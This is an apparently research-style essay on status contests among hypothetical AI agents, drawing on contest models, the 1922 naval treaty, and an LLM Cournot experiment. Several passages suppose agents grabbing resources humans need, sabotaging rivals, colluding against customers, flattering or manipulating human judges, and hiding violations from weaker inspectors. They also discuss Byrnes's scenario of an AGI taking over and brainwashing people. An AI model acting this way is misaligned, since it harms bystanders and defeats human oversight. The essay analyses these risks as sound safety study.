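The agents' preferences might increase the harm to outsiders. An agent that wants something besides rank would prefer a contest whose prizes are useful to it. Computing power, land and energy help with almost any goal, so two agents might choose to compete over these resources, which humans need, rather than over chess problems. Hawaiian chiefs likewise bought cannons, which were useful in war, as well as mirrors.

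But the same preference would help humans if the agents cared about them even slightly. Suppose two contests require the same resources and confer the same rank, but one also cures diseases. Even a very weak concern for people would lead an agent to choose that one.

### Splitting one hierarchy into many

Tarko's *Polycentric status contests* (2026) is more optimistic about markets. It starts from Hirsch's worry that contests over positional goods will crowd out the ordinary benefits of trade as societies get richer. Tarko classifies positional goods to explain why some contests do more damage than others, and then models how suppliers respond when the price of such a good changes.

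The model predicts that markets will split the worst kinds of positional good into several competing hierarchies and make some others disappear. For example, if membership in the only fashionable club becomes very expensive, entrepreneurs can open other clubs whose members admire different things. Markets also tend to turn the most damaging status contests into contests for prestige. Desmichel and Rucker (2024), in *Dominance versus Prestige Hierarchies*, explain that hierarchies based on dominance encourage threats and manipulation, while those based on prestige encourage people to show their talent. Tarko thinks governments often do the opposite of markets by propping up a single hierarchy.

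Splitting a hierarchy does not always reduce what the rivals spend. Suppose the ten rivals in the contest model split into five pairs, each with its own prize.

| Contest | Value of each first place | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rivals, one hierarchy | 2,400 | 2,160 |
| Five pairs | 2,400 | 6,000 |
| Five pairs | 864 | 2,160 |
| Five pairs | 480 | 1,200 |

The split saves resources only if being first of two is worth less than 36 percent as much as being first of ten. That seems likely for people, who usually admire a national champion more than a village one. It is less clear for an agent that only wants to beat its nearest rival.

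Markets also protect outsiders only from costs that someone has to pay. The chiefs bought their mirrors from merchants who competed to offer them alternatives, but they obtained the labour by command. AI rivals might likewise split into many small hierarchies that all draw on the same electricity grid and release heat into the same atmosphere. Some measures of status are also hard to split into separate hierarchies. An agent could decide to care only about its rank in poetry, but a rival with far more computing power could still outbid it for electricity.

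### Why status can encourage more easily than it restrains

Fershtman and Weiss (1996), in *Social Rewards, Externalities and Stable Preferences*, argue that contempt can't discourage harmful acts as effectively as admiration encourages helpful ones, at least in the long run. They ask whether people who care about status would survive in a society where only economic success determines which preferences spread, for instance because richer parents can do more to shape their children's values.

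In the model, people meet in random pairs and each chooses how much of some activity to do. Doing more than average raises or lowers a person's status, depending on what society admires. Some people care about status and others don't. People either can tell which kind of partner they have or learn it by adjusting to each other over many rounds.

A numerical example shows how the model works. Let $x$ be how much one person does and $y$ how much the partner does, and let the person's economic payoff be

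$$x(6+y) - x^2.$$

Each person gains from the partner's activity and does more when the partner does more. If the partner chooses $y$, someone indifferent to status does best by choosing $x = (6+y)/2$. Someone who cares about status chooses $(7+y)/2$ if each unit of the activity also brings one unit of pleasure from status, and $(5+y)/2$ if each unit brings one unit of shame. The table gives only the economic payoffs, without the pleasure or shame.

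| Person | Partner | Payoff when the activity earns status | Payoff when the activity costs status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Indifferent | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Cares | Indifferent | 37.8 | 33.8 |
| Indifferent | Cares | 40.1 | 32.1 |
| Cares | Cares | 42.0 | 30.0 |

When the activity earns status, a person does better by caring about status, whichever kind of partner they meet (37.8 against 36.0, and 42.0 against 40.1), but when it costs status, they do worse. The partner's reaction explains the difference. Someone who does more than is strictly in their own interest gets more from the partner, which outweighs the extra effort, while someone who holds back out of shame gets less. For caring to help, the reward must also be modest. In this example, people who cared would do worse among indifferent people if each unit brought more than nine units of pleasure.

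Fershtman and Weiss give education and pollution as examples. A concern for status can lead people to get more schooling, but one that made them pollute less would die out, so societies use laws against pollution.

The result is only partly reassuring, because nothing in the table depends on how the activity affects everyone else. These effects fall equally on people who care about status and people who don't, so they don't change which kind does better. If AI agents admired one another for controlling land, the wish for that admiration could survive just as well as a scientist's wish for recognition. If this argument is right, status can drive agents to do more of an activity, whether it is good or bad, and shame will not reliably stop them.

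All this matters for AI agents only if something selects them for economic success, as buyers might by choosing the most profitable systems. A developer could directly build an agent to feel shame about harming people. The model predicts that this agent would earn less than competitors without shame, so its developer might face pressure to remove the shame.

### Producing and grabbing

An agent that wants to be richer than its rival can produce more wealth or take it from others. Amegashie (2024) models this choice in *The Importance of Social Status in a Rent-Seeking Society*. Each of several identical rivals divides a limited amount of effort between producing wealth and fighting over what others have produced. Part of everyone's output is secure, and the rest goes into a common pool that the rivals divide according to how hard they fight for it. Status depends on having more wealth than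 average.

Suppose two rivals fight equally hard and half of all output is secure. If one produces 8 more units, it keeps 4 and the other 4 go into a contested pool, which the rivals split evenly. The producer gains 6 and its rival gains 2, so its lead grows by 4. If it instead uses the same effort to take 4 units from its rival, it gains 4 and its lead grows by 8. Grabbing is therefore the better choice only for an agent that values its lead over its wealth. If all output were secure, the producer would keep all 8 units and its lead would grow by 8, so even an agent that cared only about rank would have reason to produce.

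Amegashie finds that the effect of a stronger concern for status depends on how secure property is, how many rivals there are, and whether they have effort to spare. If they have none, each hour they spend fighting is an hour they can't spend producing. A stronger concern for status then increases fighting and cuts production if property is very insecure and there are many rivals, but reduces fighting if property is very secure. When the rivals have effort to spare, a stronger concern for status increases both production and fighting, however secure property is. Better security raises production but can also raise fighting, because richer rivals have more worth taking.

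AI agents that could run extra copies of themselves might often have effort to spare, at least until they ran out of hardware. In that case, a stronger wish for rank would lead to more fighting even if property were secure.

The rivals in this model take only from each other, so it leaves out bystanders. If agents could also take from humans, humans would have some protection in a race between two rivals. An agent that takes 4 units from a human increases its lead over its rival by 4, while taking 4 from the rival increases it by 8. Humans would be the better target only if robbing them took less than half as much effort. With ten rivals, this protection nearly vanishes. Taking 4 units from one of the other nine barely lowers their average, so the agent's lead over that average grows by only 4.4. Humans would also be much easier to rob than another superhuman agent.

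### What AI rivals might compete over

The cases suggest that outsiders do well when they help decide what earns rank, as Athenian citizens did, or when the contest happens to produce something they can use, as science does. If AI agents cared only about one another's opinion, humans would have no say in what earned rank. People would have to rely on useful by-products, unless designers had built the agents to admire something good for people.

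| What earns rank | What humans could lose | What humans could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Electricity, chips and the time of people who read the results | Knowledge, if the agents publish it in a usable form |
| Computing power | Electricity, chips, land and a cooler planet | Spare capacity, if the agents rent it out |
| Territory | Places to live and grow food | The price of the land, if the agents buy it |
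| Service to humans | Attention, independence and safety from sabotage | Whatever the agents count as service |

If two agents valued being the best mathematician as much as owning the largest cluster, they might spend as much on electricity in a race to prove theorems as in a race to build clusters. The race to prove theorems would leave theorems behind, but these might not reach outsiders. An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince a rival that it has proved a theorem without revealing the proof, so the two could settle in private which was better.

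A race for computing power produces machines that could be useful to people, but only if the owners have a reason to share them. A race for territory is worse for humans because the supply of territory is almost fixed.

The agents might come to judge status by these more harmful measures simply because they are easy to apply. One agent can count another's chips or survey its land. A computer can check a proof, but deciding which of two proofs is more important takes judgement. Comparing how much good two agents have done for people is harder still, since it requires estimating what would have happened without each agent.

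A contest among agents to serve humans would most resemble the Athenian system, and it could do much good. But an agent that wanted the highest score could choose patients who were easy to cure, make people depend on its help, or damage a rival's record. For example, if two agents ranked themselves by how many patients their hospitals cured, one could move ahead by interrupting the other's supply of medicine, leaving the patients in much the same position as the villagers of Armagnac.

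## What could restrain the rivals or protect the bystanders

Rivals for rank can all spend less without any of them losing their place, which gives them a reason to agree on limits. But an agreement that suits the rivals may do little for anyone else.

### Equal cuts and equal reserves

In the contest model, a rival's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If every rival halves its spending, each has the same chance of winning as before at half the cost. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses a bidding game with the same arithmetic. Two agents bid for a resource worth 2, and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. Selfish players each bid 0.5, receive half the resource and gain 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still receives half and gains 0.9.

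Rivals could also agree to leave some resources to humans. Suppose one agent would otherwise control 60 units of land and its rival 50, and each leaves 10 units to humans. They then have 50 and 40, so the lead is still 10. An agent that cares only about its lead loses nothing, while one that wants as much land as possible loses 10 units. In this respect, humans might find it easier to live alongside agents that want only rank.

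The rivals would first have to agree on what counts as rank. Suppose one holds 60 units and the other holds 40. If both give up half, their shares stay the same, but the lead shrinks from 20 units to 10. If each gives up 20 units, the lead stays at 20, but the leader now has twice as much as its rival instead of one and a half times as much.

A concern for rank can also prevent useful agreements. *How status seeking may prevent Coasean bargaining* (Grolleau, Marciano and Mzoughi, 2018) describes two people, A, who starts with 10, and B, who starts with 20. A deal would raise A to 30 and B to 25. B cares equally about his own payoff and his lead over A, so the deal would lower his satisfaction from 15 to 10, and he blocks it. A could pay him to accept. The paper puts the necessary payment at 10, but by its own formula about 3.3 would bring B back to 15, because a payment makes A poorer as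 well as B richer. A leading AI agent might similarly refuse to share a new power station that would help its rival more, and both would keep drawing on the grid that humans use.

### Why rivals would cheat

Each rival would still be tempted to break a truce. In the earlier example, where two rivals each valued first place at 2,400, each could expect 900 a round if both kept their spending low. A rival that cheated could expect about 1,003 a round, but only 600 once the other found out and returned to full competition. Cheating therefore gains about 103 for each round it goes unnoticed and loses 300 for each round of renewed competition.

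Deeper spending cuts are harder to maintain. If both rivals spend only 1, each expects 1,199. If one secretly spends 48 instead, it expects about 2,303, a gain of 1,104 in a single round. The other would have to compete at full strength for two rounds to cancel that gain.

This reasoning assumes that the honest rival can still respond. If a brief head start gives the cheat a permanent lead, no later punishment will matter. Inspectors would therefore have to discover cheating while the other side could still catch up. They would also have to measure whatever confers rank, including anything the rivals might start competing over instead, without showing either rival where the other is easiest to attack.

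### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922, five naval powers agreed on something close to a proportional cut. Their treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), capped replacement tonnage for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few exceptions, none of them could start a new capital ship for ten years. The powers were competing for security as well as status, so the treaty is better evidence about how rivals limit a race than about what status-seekers want.

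The treaty defined how to measure a ship's tonnage and named the ships each country could keep. Countries had to announce the size of each replacement ship and the dates of its construction. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, countries scrapped their ships as the treaty directed, and finance ministers cut defence budgets. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that governments had mostly decided on these cuts already. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume that there would be no great war for ten years, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that Japan could not afford the fleet it planned. This weakens the case that the treaty caused the savings. But the treaty may still have helped, because a government that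 wants to spend less may be afraid to do so alone.

The competition then moved to cruisers. The treaty limited a cruiser's size and guns but not how many each country could build. Costlow cites the historian Sadao Asada, who wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit cruisers too, in a new treaty that also extended the pause in building battleships through 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

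Naval Gazing (2018) reports that Japan also cheated extensively and that its Mogami-class cruisers were probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. The article concludes that the treaty still stopped the arms race. Foreign observers could count a rival's ships much more easily than they could determine their tonnage.

The ratio between the fleets caused lasting resentment. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength in capital ships but got 60 percent. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Katō Tomosaburō thought Japan had done well, because the limits also held back two much stronger rivals. Another senior officer, Katō Kanji, wept and declared that war with America had begun.

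The U.S. Naval Institute argues that by 1936, years of negotiation had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status". Japan demanded equality, Britain and the United States refused, and Japan walked out of the talks. An equal cut may leave every rival's rank unchanged, but a published ratio makes the ranking official, and a rival that hoped to rise has to give up that hope.

A treaty among AI agents could limit chips or electricity, which inspectors can measure. Rivals might then compete through whatever the treaty left out, such as better software, which could make the same chips far more useful without any visible construction. Agents might also build much faster than shipyards did, which would leave less time to respond to cheating.

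The taxpayers who saved money in the 1920s had some influence over the governments that negotiated. In the United States, popular support for disarmament helped bring about the conference. Humans might have no comparable influence over a truce between AI agents.

### Does rank have to be shown by waste?

Agents could avoid some of the spending if they had a less wasteful way to show their rank. Veblen thought that display had to be wasteful to work, and in 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi argued something similar about animals. According to his "handicap principle", a signal is reliable because it burdens the animal that sends it. A peacock's train shows his quality because a weaker bird could not bear the burden. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that other biologists disputed the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he claimed supported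 it.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call Zahavi's idea mistaken and try to explain how it became so widely accepted. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, argue that an honest signaller may give up nothing, and that the trade-off a dishonest signaller would face keeps signals honest.

Suppose a reputation as a top agent is worth 10 units of resources, and an agent can earn it by solving a set of very hard problems. A weak agent would need 15 units to fake the solutions, so it doesn't try. A strong agent can solve them with 1 unit, or with no extra resources if it needed the answers anyway. The test is reliable because faking the solutions takes more than the reputation is worth. Making the strong agent use another 5 units of electricity would not make the test more reliable.

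AI agents seem well placed to use tests that use few resources. Two rivals could set each other new problems, or let a program they both trust examine their records and report only which of them has more chips. But an agent might refuse an inspection that could reveal its secrets or weak points. It might also prepare so narrowly for a test that its score is a poor measure of its general ability.

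Cheap tests of ability would save the most resources if the agents built clusters only to demonstrate a hidden ability. If rank comes from owning the larger cluster, the agents can learn from a test who is ahead, but the result gives neither a reason to stop building. By the contest model's reasoning, accurate measurement might discourage a rival that was far behind but lead evenly matched rivals to spend more.

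### When a truce leaves outsiders worse off

Two agents might agree to stop attacking each other's data centres, since the attacks harm them both, but continue to discharge hot water into a river where people fish. The Peace of God had a similar gap, because a knight could keep Bishop Warin's oath and still burn a mill on campaign.

Cooperation among the rivals can even be the source of the harm. Besides the bidding game, Yao and colleagues had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play a Cournot game. In the usual version, companies choose how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. If two agents sell $x_1$ and $x_2$, the first gains

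$$x_1(15 - x_1 - x_2).$$

The expression in brackets is the price, and production costs nothing. If each agent maximises its own profit, they each sell 5 units at a price of 5. If they cooperate, they each sell 3.75 units at a price of 7.5.

The agents in the experiment moved from the first outcome to the second without exchanging messages. Both began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers raised one agent's output to 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the researchers cut the first agent's output to 2.5.

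The same formula describes two buyers when each unit is worth 15 to a buyer and the price equals the total quantity they buy. The table adds the effect on the people the agents trade with, whom Yao and colleagues do not count, and a case in which each agent cares only about gaining more than the other.

| What the agents do | Units each | Price if they sell | Price if they buy | Agents' combined gain | Surplus of the people they trade with |
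|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek only a larger gain than the other's | 7.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 112.5 |
| Maximise their own gains | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | 3.75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.3 | 28.1 |

When sellers who were maximising their own profits begin to cooperate, they gain about 6 in total and their customers lose about 22. Customers lose even more if the sellers had been competing for rank, because that rivalry had driven the price down to the cost of production.

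If the rival agents are buyers, a truce between them lowers the price. This hurts the sellers but helps other buyers, such as a household buying electricity in the same market. Rivals building computing clusters mostly buy things that people need, so many people would be better off if the rivals held back. The same kind of agreement between rivals that sell medicine or food could hurt people.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that AI agents would arrange a truce by themselves. Agents told to consider only the current round behaved selfishly. Agents told to maximise their total over many rounds, without further guidance, changed their choices very slowly. Agents cooperated when the prompt encouraged it. In the bidding game, that prompt explained why equal cuts would help everyone and advised the agent to bid low, match a low bid and punish exploitation.

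Cooperation also weakened as the last round approached, and in games with more than two agents it failed when each could see only the combined total. It stopped abruptly when one agent valued the good much more than the other. The naval powers had dealt with inequality by agreeing on unequal shares. Closely matched agents might reach a truce more easily, and in the contest model they also spend the most without one.

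### Taxing the race

A tax could impose the equal cut that rivals fail to agree on. In *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services*, Frank (1996) suggests surcharges on upgrades to publicly funded services. For example, parents who choose child care that costs $100 more than the basic kind might have to pay an extra $200 or $300. Elsewhere he has proposed a progressive tax on a household's total consumption.

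In the contest model, such a tax works well. Suppose two rivals each value first place at 2,400 and pay a surcharge on the electricity they use to compete. Each still spends 600 and wins half the time, but part of the 600 now goes to the government. The table applies this to the electricity market from the earlier example, where human buyers had a surplus of 1,250 before the race.

| Surcharge | Rivals pay in total | Spent on electricity | Tax revenue | Human buyers' surplus |
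|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | 800 |
| 100% | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 994 |
| 200% | 1,200 | 400 | 800 | 1,071 |

With a 100 percent surcharge, human buyers who received all the revenue would have 1,594 in total, more than they had before the race. The rivals would be no worse off than without the surcharge, because they would have spent the money competing anyway.

A real tax would be harder to design. Officials cannot see why an agent wants electricity, and a tax on all large users would also fall on a hospital's computers. Rivals could move to a country without the tax or compete over something it did not cover. The revenue would help a poor tenant only if the government passed it on, and Kashdan and Klein's doubts about relying on governments apply here. Above all, someone has to be able to collect the tax, and agents that built their own power stations and ignored the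 tax office would pay nothing.

### Owning and protecting what people need

In the earlier electricity example, humans gained as a group only if they owned most of the supply, and individuals who owned nothing still lost. A public fund could spread the owners' income more evenly. If people could not sell their shares in the fund, an agent that expected a shortage could not buy up those shares in advance.

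Income alone might not secure food for bystanders if the rivals also wanted farmland. A right to a certain amount of land, water and electricity would protect them better. This right would write the equal reserve into law, and agents that cared only about rank would lose nothing as long as all of them respected it.

Enforcement would have to make violations unprofitable. Suppose an agent gains 10 by taking protected land, and the authorities catch it a quarter of the time and take the land back. It expects to gain 7.5, so only a fine above 30 will deter it. If the agent cares only about rank, the fine also has to fall on that agent alone, because fining all the rivals equally would leave their ranks unchanged.

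The rivals might help enforce the law. An agent that takes human land moves ahead of its rival, so the rival has a reason to expose it. The rival could instead take the same amount of land, and the two might even agree to do so. Neither would gain rank, but if they also valued the land for its own sake, both would be better off, and the humans would lose twice as much.

Laws protect people from agents only if enforcers can control those agents. Humans would therefore need to establish their rights, and reliable ways to enforce them, before the agents became self-sufficient.

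### Building agents without the drive

Developers could at least avoid rewarding an agent for its leaderboard position or margin of victory. But the agent might still learn to care about rank from human writing, or from the Approval Reward that Byrnes wants to keep.

Byrnes argues in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that brain-like AGI without Approval Reward would pursue its goal ruthlessly. If its goal were for people to like its answers now, it would try to convince them whether or not it was right. If its goal were to please people in the long run, it would have a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

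Byrnes's preferred alternative is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would dislike being confused, take pride in working things out and tell people what it had found even if they didn't want to hear it. Such an agent would presumably care less about its rank than one that mainly wanted admiration, though it might still want to be known as the one who was right. Byrnes expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the others he has considered are worse.

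A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested making AIs averse to risk, an idea that William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley develop in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Such an agent would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes doubted that this would work once the AI could act freely in the world, because it could then take what it wanted without accepting anyone's offer. The reader disagreed. Rivalry would create another problem, because paying two rivals equally raises neither one's rank, and paying one more lowers the other's.

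### Humans as rivals, judges or bystanders

Designers might also influence the role that humans play, for example by choosing whose approval an agent wants.

| Role of humans | How they affect an agent's rank | What they risk | What might protect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Their losses raise it | Deliberate sabotage | Being too far behind to matter |
| Judges | Their approval raises it | Flattery, deception, manipulation and lost time | Independent ways to check what agents tell them |
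| Bystanders | They don't affect it | High prices, damaged resources and stray attacks | Secure rights, useful property or agents that care about them |

Being a rival looks like the most dangerous position for humans. An equal reserve would then lower the agents' standing, because whatever they left to humans would strengthen a competitor. If an agent has 60 units of land and humans have 40, giving the humans 10 of the agent's units cuts its lead from 20 to zero. Humans might be safe if they were so far behind that the agent stopped comparing itself with them, but then they would be bystanders again, and an agent that wanted the largest possible lead might never stop making the comparison.

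Humans could act as judges and reward agents for helping people. But Byrnes warns that an agent that wanted the judges' approval might manipulate them instead. Even an AGI that takes pride in being helpful might become a flatterer, since people don't usually see someone who keeps arguing with them as helpful. The benefits might also go only to the people whose opinion counted, as they often did in Athens.

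Competing for rank gives agents no motive to deceive or sabotage bystanders, but also none to spare them. Designers could try to address this by building agents that compete only with one another and still care about human welfare, so that they weigh harm to people when choosing how to compete. How much this helped would depend on how strongly the agents cared, since an agent might accept serious harm to people if it cared more about coming first.

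Humans might also judge in a limited way, by disqualifying agents that broke certain rules and leaving the agents to rank those that remained. An agent that had passed inspection would gain nothing by charming the inspectors further, so it would make fewer demands on their attention. But an agent could still gain by hiding a violation, and inspectors much less capable than the agent might never find out.
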